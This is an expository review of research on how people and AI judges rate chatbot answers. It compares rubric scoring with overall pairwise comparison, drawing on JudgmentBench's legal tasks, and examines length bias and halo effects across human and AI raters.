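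Training on human attribute scores brought no clear gain either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. They tested both on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%, and the one trained on all five scored 92.4%. The difference is small, and a test of overall choices suits a model trained on overall scores. The same team later dropped RewardBench, partly because the best models were scoring above 95% and formatting revealed some of the correct choices.

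Separate safety ratings seem to have been more useful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) found that language models trained on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly better than models trained on single preferences. But it used the training method from *Safe RLHF* for the separate preferences and ordinary RLHF for the single ones, so the method may explain some of the improvement. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues similarly found that training on overall preferences made a model notably more helpful but improved its safety much less than their own method did.

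These results may differ because some criteria conflict more than others. Correctness and helpfulness rise and fall together in the HelpSteer2 data, so a second score adds little. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so a single preference doesn't show which of them the rater favoured. If this explanation is right, developers should gain most from separating criteria that conflict. Nobody has tested this by varying how strongly the criteria conflict while keeping the training method the same.

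### Different questions for different people

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends splitting feedback because the right role for raters depends on the question, a reason unrelated to cognitive load. Raters can play three roles. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, which means their decision counts because they represent the public, even if there is no correct answer.

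Each role calls for different raters and a different way of checking their work. Coyne's examples include these four:

| Question | Role of the raters | Whom to choose | How to check the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extend the developer's judgment | People likely to judge as the developer would | Compare with the developer's own answers |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Provide evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Look for agreement between raters |
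| Are these song lyrics offensive to repeat? | Provide evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Do not expect agreement |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political dispute? | Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Do not expect agreement |

A single overall verdict forces one group of raters to answer all of these questions at once. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters agree so little. OpenAI told annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Someone following that instruction can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the standards of their community.

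Asking the same raters separate questions would not be enough, because each question has to go to people who can answer it well. For the two cold treatments, physicians should judge whether antibiotics would work, and people like the Bangalore participants should say which advice they would accept.

Coyne's argument also implies that when raters represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of the answer, and a developer who removes unusual raters to increase agreement removes the minority. By this reasoning, the rise in agreement that Dai and colleagues found is good news for questions about facts, but less clearly so for questions about offence, where low agreement might accurately reflect public opinion.

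Coyne does not test the proposal, which would be expensive because each quality needs its own raters, instructions and checks. The proposal also leaves open how much each quality should count. Coyne replies that overall judgments contain hidden weights too, and that developers can decide, as with everything else, whether to set the weights themselves, look for evidence about them, or let a representative group choose them.

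## Rubric scores against overall comparisons

HealthBench and PRBench left open whether rubric scores work better than overall verdicts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both methods on the same legal tasks. Overall comparisons put the answers in the intended order more often than rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. But the better answers were nearly always longer, which may explain much of the advantage. The two methods also differ in ways other than whether they split the judgment into criteria.

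### Thirty legal tasks, judged two ways

The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test set from the legal AI company Harvey that reproduces the work of large law firms, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting questions for a client interview. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it. Answers earn points for particular content, structure and style, and lose points for faults such as invented facts.

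A legal memo has no answer key, so the researchers built differences in quality into the answers. They told Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The intended order served as a standard that didn't depend on either rating method. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. They were also subtle, since another model, GPT-5.4, chose the higher of two neighbouring levels only 69 times out of 100 for one pair of levels and 67 for the other. Some "excellent" answers may have been no better than "good" ones, so even a perfect judge might not have matched the intended order every time.

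The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. Together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric scores | Overall comparisons | Guessing |
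|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% | 50% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 | 0 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes | |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the first row runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Why one gap looks so much bigger

The gap looks modest in the first row and very large in the second because the first row shows how often a single judgment was right, while the second pools many lawyers' judgments. To calculate the rank correlation in the second row, the researchers combined the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task and method, then checked the order of the three levels.

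When judgments are pooled, a modest advantage in individual accuracy becomes a large one. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of picking the better answer, and their errors are unrelated, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons put two levels in the right order for 91% of tasks on average, and pooled rubric scores did so for 57%.

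The correlation also uses a different scale. With three levels, a perfect order scores 1, an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. An average of 0.908 therefore means most tasks were ordered perfectly, while 0.150 is not far above guessing.

More lawyers would push the comparisons closer to a perfect order, as long as most lawyers judge each pair correctly, but they might not help the rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that averaging more rubric scores only makes the estimate of each level's score more precise, so extra raters won't correct a rubric that puts the levels in the wrong order.

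The pooled figure matters more to someone ranking a few AI systems with many raters. A developer who collects one judgment per pair gets labels that are right 67% or 54% of the time, although training a reward model on thousands of such labels also does some pooling.

The experiment provides little evidence about which method makes lawyers more consistent with one another, because different lawyers rarely saw identical answers. Rubric scores had a reliability of 0.442 on the 206 occasions when different lawyers scored the same answer, but only three comparisons overlapped in this way. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each was right 66.9% of the time and they shared no other tendencies (0.669² + 0.331²).

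### Why the rubrics separated the answers so poorly

Most criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. Answers from two different levels earned the same points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. When the points differed, the higher-level answer earned more in only 53% to 57% of cases.

One likely reason is that many criteria check whether an answer contains something, rather than how well it deals with it. Under HealthBench's criterion about antibiotics, for example, a bare statement that they don't treat viral infections earns the same seven points as a careful explanation. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined, 80% of the 84 criteria related to the six qualities they had varied, but mostly to completeness. An answer with deeper analysis and better judgment could therefore get the same score as a weaker one that covers the same points.

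Yang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the rubrics Harvey supplied and accept that other rubrics might do better. A rubric listing the six qualities would be an obvious candidate, but it would have an unfair advantage because its author would know exactly how the researchers had made the answers differ.

Two other explanations fit the data less well. The lawyers' total scores were spread widely, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy. Removing the penalties for faults also changed little. Removing them did matter when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics. It gave better answers more points but also deducted more, so the average totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 from the lowest level to the highest. Perhaps longer answers gave it more places to find fault. Like the lawyers, all eight AI judges in the study recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them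 with rubrics.

The lawyers also did not have to make difficult trade-offs, because the better answer was meant to be better on all six qualities. According to the cognitive load argument, rating criteria separately helps most when each answer is better in some respects, so JudgmentBench tested conditions that favoured overall comparisons. When GPT-5.4 judged answers with mixed strengths, it put 58% of pairs in the intended order by comparing them and 45% by rubric, but the researchers did not repeat this test with lawyers.

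### How much of the advantage comes from length

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also longer. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Length may have influenced the lawyers, but they didn't simply pick the longer answer, or they would have been right 99.3% of the time instead of 66.9%.

To find out, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept each excellent answer but had the model write a new version of the weaker one, reversing the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

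Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model in which the excellent answer wins 50 + *Q* + *L* percent of the time when it is longer and 50 + *Q* − *L* percent when it is shorter. *L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else. Setting these percentages equal to 70.3 and 43.7 gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. Length then accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original lead over chance, and without it they would win 57.0% of the time.

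If the same proportion applied to the main result, about a third of the comparisons' 16.9-point lead over chance would remain. They would then be right about 55.7% of the time, barely more than the rubrics' 54.2%. This doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because it corrects only the comparisons for length. Length may have helped the rubric scores too, since longer answers have more room to satisfy a rubric's criteria, but nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

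The 55.7% is also very uncertain. Between 6% and 57% of the lead could plausibly remain after removing the effect of length, which puts the corrected figure between about 51% and 60%. The estimate comes from only 12 lawyers, and every pair in the follow-up included an excellent answer.

It is also unclear whether a correction should remove the whole effect of length. A good legal answer may be long because it deals with exceptions and competing interpretations, and Yang and colleagues stress that length can be part of quality. When the model rewrites a weaker answer at greater length, it may also add useful analysis, which would give the lawyers good reason to change their minds. The follow-up can't separate these possibilities from a bias towards long answers. The distinction matters to developers because a reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to reward length for its own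 sake.

The time saving is also ambiguous. Lawyers may have compared answers quickly because comparing is easier, or because they used shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Slower comparisons were right 70.8% of the time and quicker ones 64.9%.

### Comparing or scoring

JudgmentBench compared rubric scoring, in which lawyers scored one answer at a time on many criteria, with a method in which they compared two answers and made one overall judgment. The methods differ in both the use of separate criteria and the number of answers judged at once, so either difference could explain the result.

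Educators have long argued for comparing pieces of work, whether assessors judge them overall or one criterion at a time. In comparative judgment, assessors look at two essays at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, usually the same one developers use for reward models, then turns their choices into a scale. Comparative judgment goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at telling two things apart than at giving each a value.

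Alastair Pollitt, who helped revive comparative judgement for marking, argued in 2012 that it removes differences in severity between markers, a point repeated in *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* (2022). A strict marker may take five points off every essay, but this affects both essays in a pair equally, so it can't change which one wins.

Comparative judgment is usually but not always reliable. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues pooled 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and found that reliability varied widely and depended on the number of comparisons. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) explains that researchers use two estimates of reliability. Both describe the finished scale, so a high figure, like JudgmentBench's 0.908, doesn't mean that single comparisons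 are reliable.

Differences in severity between lawyers can't explain the JudgmentBench result, because each lawyer who used a rubric on a task scored all three levels. A strict lawyer would have lowered all three scores without changing their order. If comparing helped, it must have been for some reason other than removing those differences.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that someone who scores answers separately can penalise only one of them for a fault that both share. Professional translators in the study marked errors either in one translation at a time or in two side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time when they worked on one at a time, and 68% of the time when they saw both side by side.

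Translators also agreed most on which translation was better when they marked errors in the translations side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that an overall choice puts more load on working memory because translators must weigh accuracy against style. Their study did not measure this load, though, and translators who mark errors may simply read more carefully.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* better isolates the effect of comparing. Fifteen experts judged Chinese paintings on the same five criteria, including overall quality, both by scoring them and by comparing them directly. To make the results comparable, the researchers converted each expert's scores into preferences, so a painting with a 4 beat one with a 3. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted scores. The advantage of comparing was largest for overall quality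 and smallest for colour.

The converted scores were at a disadvantage because an expert who gave two paintings a 4 might still have preferred one. The experts also always scored the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, when they knew them better. Even so, this is fair evidence that comparing improves agreement when the criteria stay the same.

For chatbot answers, the evidence is less favourable. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged the overall quality of answers to 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, both one at a time and in pairs. Agreement (kappa) was 0.40 for direct preferences and 0.38 for preferences inferred from scores. On the original scales, agreement was higher for scores (0.48) than for preferences (0.43). The researchers found no evidence that preferences are better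 data, but they had deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have limited agreement under both methods.

The two methods may not measure quite the same thing. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the same winner, or a tie, with both methods in only 60% of cases. An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found that people's scores and comparisons gave different results for about 59% of pairs. In most of these, one method produced a tie and the other didn't. The two methods produced opposite winners for about 14% of pairs.

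Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of feedback and used them to pick a chatbot's answers. When people judged the answers by comparing them, the model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference system by 11.2 points, and the model trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison model and 5.0 for the score model. Each model therefore did better than the other when answers were judged by the method it was trained on. JudgmentBench partly avoided this problem by using a standard that neither method produced.

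Studies of AI judges have tested more of the possible combinations of scoring or comparing answers, by criterion or overall. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well AI judges predict people's preferences between pieces of code. A judge that scored each answer on separate criteria matched people's choices about 50% of the time, compared with 61.8% for one that compared the answers on each criterion and 60.4% for one that gave a single overall verdict. The two criterion-based judges used criteria generated in different ways, which may explain some of the gap between them. But according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, a judge that compared exam answers with a rubric did no better than one that scored them.

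Side by side, the studies look like this:

| Study and measure | Split, scored | Split, compared | Overall, scored | Overall, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: pairs in intended order | 54.2% | – | – | 66.9% |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*: agreement | 0.31 | 0.37 | – | – |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English: agreement | 0.22 | 0.25 | – | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German: agreement | 0.23 | 0.36 | – | 0.24 |
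| Dsouza and Kovatchev: agreement | – | – | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| *CriterAlign*, AI judge: match with people's choices | about 50% | 61.8% | – | 60.4% |

Figures are comparable only within a row. In rows with both split columns, comparing beats scoring. In rows with both compared columns, splitting does no harm and sometimes helps. This suggests that JudgmentBench's rubrics did badly because lawyers applied them to one answer at a time, or because the criteria were poorly matched to the differences between answers, rather than because splitting itself makes judgments worse. The evidence is thin, because Song's translators split their judgments by marking errors rather than scoring criteria, and no study with human raters covers all four combinations.

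Comparing also becomes slower relative to scoring as the number of answers grows, which JudgmentBench's timings don't show. Three answers make three pairs, so comparing every pair takes as many judgments as scoring every answer, but ten answers make 45 pairs. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing all 45 pairs would take 86 minutes, and scoring all ten answers would take 47. The painting experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours scoring, even though they compared only half the possible pairs. Raters can skip more pairs than that, but each comparison they skip leaves less information about the order.

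Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, analysed the two methods with tasks for online workers. Comparisons were typically faster and less noisy than scores, but each one usually carried less information because it showed which item was better but not by how much. They found that comparing gives more accurate estimates only when it is sufficiently less noisy than scoring.

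### Qualities that a rubric leaves out

Yang and colleagues also suggest that legal work has qualities, such as persuasive force, that lawyers recognise but can't easily list in advance. Sadler (2009) makes this argument about university marking in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. He describes markers who realise that an essay's merit depends on something missing from the published criteria, but who have to ignore it if they follow the rules.

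In Sadler's view, this can happen with any list, because a list is only a sample of the qualities that might matter. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have gone on. A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because some qualities don't yet have a name, and others may be impossible to put into words, so that people learn to recognise them only through experience.

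He proposes a strict test for a list of criteria. Nobody should find an outstanding piece of work that falls short on one of the criteria, or a mediocre one that does well on all of them. *SoK* describes a case that comes close to failing the second half of the test. An AI judge was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish exam on public procurement law, and it gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points, failing all three for fundamental errors. The criteria may have given too little weight to such errors, or the AI judge may have applied the criteria badly.

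Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics about their marking, not from experiments. He also limits his argument to open-ended work. If students have to design a solution that is correct, efficient and robust, those three criteria may cover everything that makes it good. When a chatbot gives advice about a cold, a criterion can capture whether it is right about antibiotics, but whether the advice would reassure a worried patient is harder to reduce to a list.

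JudgmentBench gives this argument little support. The most experienced lawyers benefited least from comparing, though they should have benefited most if comparing works by letting experts use knowledge that no rubric contains. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience put 55.7% of pairs in the intended order by comparing and 50.6% with rubrics. For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so the pattern may not hold more widely. Senior lawyers may also have valued something the researchers hadn't built into the answers, such as brevity, so some orderings the study counted as errors may reflect their expertise.

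The main objection to relying on unstated standards is that comparisons alone don't show why someone preferred an answer. A lawyer who prefers answer A may have noticed a subtle strength or may just like long answers. Yang and colleagues could trace the rubrics' weakness to tied criteria using the scores they already had. To investigate the comparisons, they had to collect 300 new judgments, and they still couldn't separate length from quality.

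The auditors had the same objection when they complained about "unwritten criteria" at NIH. Students, applicants and users can't challenge a standard that nobody has stated. Sadler lists fairness and openness among the reasons for publishing criteria, and accepts that overall marks suffer from fatigue, personal bias and the order in which markers read the work. But he doubts that judging one criterion at a time avoids these problems, since markers still have to use their judgment on each criterion.

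An overall comparison also doesn't produce a score that means the same thing across different sets of answers. If both answers to the man with a cold had recommended antibiotics, one would still have won, even though both would have lost points on a criterion about antibiotics.

Raters could compare answers with a rubric in front of them, as Yang and colleagues suggest, and record a reason for their choice. *SoK* notes that nobody has tested comparisons against fixed reference answers in which raters give a reason for each criterion. The rating form would also need a place to record anything the criteria missed, like the general question about harm in the tests of Sparrow.

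## Halo: when separate scores are not separate

A rater who likes an answer overall may give it high marks for everything, including qualities it lacks. Psychologists call this influence of a general impression on separate scores the halo effect, and usually trace it to *A constant error in psychological ratings*, a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. If the effect is strong, a form with four criteria records the same overall opinion four times. The fourth premise of the argument from cognitive load then fails, and averaging the scores won't cancel an error they share.

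Halo can also change which answer wins. In the invented scores for the two cold treatments, answer A beat answer B by 17 points to 14 because the rater gave B only 2 for accuracy and 2 for safety. If B's thoroughness impressed the rater enough to raise both scores to 4, B would win by 18 to 17, and the developer could not tell from B's scores that the answer prescribes a useless drug.

Halo does the most harm with answers like B, which are good in some ways and bad in others. If an answer is good throughout, a rater who scores every criterion from a general impression will be roughly right.

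### Telling halo from real correlation

Scores on two criteria can correlate without halo, because good qualities often occur together. Someone who understands an illness can usually explain it more clearly, so clear medical answers may also be more accurate. A correlation of 0.7 between accuracy and clarity scores could therefore come from halo or from a real link between the two qualities. The closely matched correctness and helpfulness scores in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data could also have either cause.

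Researchers can settle the question most directly by varying one quality while holding the others fixed. They could write a fluent and a clumsy version of the antibiotics answer, both containing the same advice. If raters gave the fluent version a higher score for accuracy, clarity must have affected that score, provided the rewriting did not change the content.

When researchers can't control the answers' qualities, they can compare correlations within and between raters. Suppose one rater's accuracy scores correlate at 0.7 with their own clarity scores, but at only 0.4 with another rater's clarity scores. A real link between accuracy and clarity raises both correlations, because both raters should notice it. One rater's personal liking for certain answers raises only the first, so the gap between them is a sign of halo. But this method misses halo that raters share. If fluent prose impresses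 everyone, it raises one rater's accuracy scores and another's clarity scores together, just as a real link would.

A third method is to have two groups rate the same outputs. The true correlations between qualities are then the same for both groups, so if one group's scores are much more strongly correlated, the cause must be the raters or the way they worked.

### Crowd workers and experts

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, using SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Five crowd workers and three people with a background in summarisation research had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues took each group's median scores, treated two criteria as if they were two raters,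 and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

For the crowd workers, alpha was between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair of criteria. The experts' scores fell into two groups. Coherence agreed with relevance (0.52) and consistency agreed with fluency (0.43), but all four pairings across the groups were slightly negative, from −0.20 to −0.15. The crowd's general impression also matched the experts' scores poorly. Alpha between crowd and experts was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance, and below zero on consistency and fluency.

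Part of this contrast comes from using alpha, which falls when two sets of scores have different averages, even if they rank the summaries in the same order. The experts gave a 4 or 5 to about nine in ten summaries for consistency and for fluency, but to fewer than half for coherence. The two groups of criteria in their scores may therefore partly reflect which criteria most summaries did well on. SummEval had also found that the crowd's scores correlated highly across criteria, while the experts' scores separated the criteria more clearly, so the difference probably doesn't depend on alpha alone.

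It is less clear that expertise caused the difference. The experts also had a second round to correct their scores, and their agreement with one another rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Crowd workers given the same chance might have separated the criteria better too.

### Supervisors and language assessors

Employers have long asked supervisors to rate staff on separate dimensions of performance. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* (2022) reanalysed two samples of such ratings, covering 392 and 342 employees, and divided the variation in scores by source. The dimensions explained only 1% to 11% of the variation. A general effect across dimensions explained more than 27%, and effects tied to the rater explained more than 49%.

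These figures don't isolate halo, because a general effect would also appear if employees really were good or bad at most parts of their jobs. Rater effects can include strictness as well as halo, and according to the study, some may reflect real information about performance, for example if two supervisors saw different parts of someone's work. Whatever the causes, the scores provided little information about an employee's particular strengths and weaknesses, which is the main purpose of separate ratings.

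Research on second-language writing shows a similar pattern. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, that 80 trained raters had scored overall and then on ten criteria. The researchers combined the scores of the 12 raters who scored consistently on every criterion into a reference score for each criterion. For each essay, they then picked one of these 12 raters at random and checked which of that rater's scores best matched the reference.

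| Reference score | Correlation with the rater's score on that criterion | Correlation with the rater's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Logicality | 0.723 | 0.762 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.696 | 0.750 |

A rater's overall score predicted the reference score for the complexity of an essay's language slightly better than the same rater's complexity score did. This is possible because the combined scores used as the reference hardly differed from one another. The combined overall score correlated at 0.976 to 0.993 with the combined scores on these three criteria.

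As Bannò and colleagues point out, both real correlation and halo could be responsible. Language learners tend to improve in several ways at once. But the raters gave their overall scores first, which may have encouraged them to make the other scores match. Any halo that the 12 raters shared became part of the reference. The overall scale also had 100 points while the criterion scales had 10, so overall scores could record finer differences.

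The narrower questions didn't improve agreement either. Among the 12 selected raters, alpha was 0.579 for the overall score and between 0.409 and 0.542 for the ten criteria. Among all 80 raters, it was 0.297 for the overall score and at most 0.278 for any criterion.

The researchers tested whether the criterion scores held any information beyond the essay's overall quality. They put every criterion on a common scale, subtracted each essay's average, and looked for aspects that were unusually weak or strong for that essay. They then measured how well a single rater could pick out these aspects, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises false alarms more than misses. Single raters averaged 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths, compared with about 12 for flagging every aspect of every essay.

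A single rater's criterion scores therefore seem to hold some information that the overall score lacks, but not much. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result and each rater's scores also contributed to the reference.

One study suggests that experienced assessors can judge many criteria separately. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025), people with professional English-teaching experience and three language models scored the same 141 literature reviews on nine criteria. The models' scores tended to match the assessors' slightly better when each criterion had its own prompt than when one prompt contained all nine. The researchers take this as a hint that the assessors, who worked through the criteria in order, were in effect making nine independent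 decisions.

The hint is weak. The researchers themselves report that the way of prompting had a limited effect. Separate prompts also made the models examine each criterion more closely (GPT-4o's comments became almost six times as long), which could explain the better match. Testing the assessors' independence would require comparing their nine scores with one another, within and between assessors.

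### AI judges with all the criteria or one at a time

AI judges make some of these questions easier to study. A human rater can't completely forget the scores they have already given an answer, but a developer can send each criterion to an AI judge in a fresh request that doesn't include its other verdicts on that answer.

An AI judge's verdict on one criterion is affected by the other criteria on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested four open models on HealthBench, the benchmark with physician-written criteria, and on two other sets. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on 88.7% of HealthBench criteria whether it saw them together or alone. Only 36% of the chatbot answers kept the same verdict on every criterion, but with up to ten criteria per answer, a change in about one verdict in nine is enough to produce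 that figure. Random variation explains little of the change, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a judgment.

Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts, and the effect grew with longer lists. On a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores shifted by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 points when it judged eight.

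Such interference is not always halo. In one example, a model gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately. When it judged them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2, whereas halo would have pulled the two scores towards each other.

The separate verdicts were not always better, either. On HealthBench, where the study used GPT-4.1 as a reference judge, two of the four models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw all the criteria together. Agreement for the smallest Qwen model rose from 72.9% to 77.3%. The other two models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly less often. The researchers accept that related criteria can sometimes supply useful context.

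Human judgments are a better standard than another model's. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three AI judges about 5,000 criterion-level questions that people had already answered. Each judge answered every question twice, once in a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in view. The researchers also repeated a tenth of the whole-rubric requests to measure how much verdicts changed when the request stayed the same.

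| AI judge | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that differed when repeating the whole-rubric request | Accuracy with the whole rubric minus accuracy one at a time | The same difference without learner essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |

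Separate requests changed more verdicts than repetition did, but did not improve accuracy overall. Two of the judges were slightly more accurate with the whole rubric, and that difference came from a single set of essays by English learners. Without those essays, none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

The human scores used as the standard may contain halo too. If the people who scored the learner essays let their general impression of an essay influence their score on each criterion, an AI judge that did the same would match them better. The comparison shows that separate requests don't make an AI judge agree more with people, but agreement measures accuracy only to the extent that those people kept the criteria separate.

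Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo directly in a study with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five criteria. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity, and Sunkavalli subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If a judge's scores for one essay are higher than predicted on all five criteria, that judge liked the essay more than the rest of the panel did, and this raised every score. Sunkavalli therefore measured halo as the average correlation between criteria in these differences from the prediction. Like the comparison between raters, this measure misses halo that the whole panel shares, because the model counts a shared impression as part of the essay's quality.

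In the planned analysis, the AI judges scoring the Portuguese essays showed halo at or above the range of trained people who had scored English ones. But the two groups had also used different scoring schemes. When Sunkavalli compared people and AI judges on the same scheme, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli therefore reports no credible excess over people and treats the question as open. In a test added after the original plan, scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the AI judges' halo.

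Verdicts can still depend heavily on one another when each criterion is judged in a separate request. For *Multi-Crit* (2025), Xiong, Ge and colleagues had people compare pairs of answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time, and looked for pairs in which one answer won on some criteria and the other on the rest. They then had 25 AI judges make the same comparisons, again one criterion at a time. On open-ended tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge most sensitive to these trade-offs, gave mixed verdicts on 66.5% of the pairs where people had. On the other third, it preferred the same answer on every criterion.

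Carelessness would probably have produced more mixed verdicts than that. A judge that flipped a coin for each of three criteria, about the average number in this test, would give mixed verdicts 75% of the time. The judge's errors on different criteria were therefore probably linked. Halo could explain the link, but so could a tendency to choose whichever answer came first. On reasoning tasks the best judge, GPT-4o, did better, with mixed verdicts on 84.4% of the relevant pairs. Xiong and colleagues did not test the judges with all the criteria at once, so their results don't show how much the separate requests helped.

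### Giving criteria to different raters

When an AI model scores each criterion in a separate request, it does not see its other scores, but it is inclined to like the same answers each time. The requests are like separate raters with identical tastes. The halved halo in Sunkavalli's test is therefore most relevant to giving each criterion to a different rater. It is less relevant to asking one person several questions in a row, because a person who has just admired an answer's clarity will remember it when judging accuracy.

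Assigning each criterion to a different rater ensures that one person's liking for an answer can affect only one of its scores. But raters may share the same impressions, and how much halo remains as a result still needs testing. If most laypeople trust a thorough answer, a layperson who scores only accuracy may still rate the antibiotics answer too highly. People's tastes vary more than one model's responses to repeated requests, so dividing the criteria might work better with people, but the AI results can't confirm this. The clinical study that divided six dimensions among three raters found reliable combined scores, though pooling three people's judgments could explain much of the gain.

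### Rating every output on one criterion first

A cheaper option is to have the same person score all the answers for accuracy, then go back and score them all for clarity. By the time the rater returns to an answer, the first impression may have faded. The rater also compares each answer with others on the same quality.

For *Multi-Crit*, nine doctoral students in computer science judged one criterion at a time and gave written reasons. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.72 on open-ended tasks and 0.81 on reasoning tasks. In 315 of the 425 pairs in the finished benchmark, they preferred different answers on different criteria, so halo didn't determine all their verdicts.

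But Xiong and colleagues mainly kept pairs with such conflicts, so that proportion does not measure how often people separate criteria in ordinary data. The annotators had also discussed practice examples until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. No comparison group saw all the criteria at once, so the study cannot show whether the annotators separated the criteria because they judged one at a time.

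### Definitions and training

Better definitions might not be enough to help raters who can't tell two criteria apart. In SummEval, the crowd workers and the experts had the same instructions, but only the experts kept the criteria apart.

More specific criteria, like many of HealthBench's, may reduce halo because a rater can look for a particular statement instead of relying on a general impression. However, the studies of agreement on HealthBench's criteria didn't measure halo, and many qualities, such as tone, don't depend on any one statement.

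The evidence that training reduces halo is mixed. The SummEval experts separated the criteria better after their training in the field and a chance to revise their scores. But the raters of the learner essays were also trained, and their overall scores still predicted the criteria better than their criterion scores did. In Sunkavalli's audit, trained human raters showed about as much halo as the AI judges. None of these studies assigned some raters to training and others to none, so they can't show how much halo training removes.

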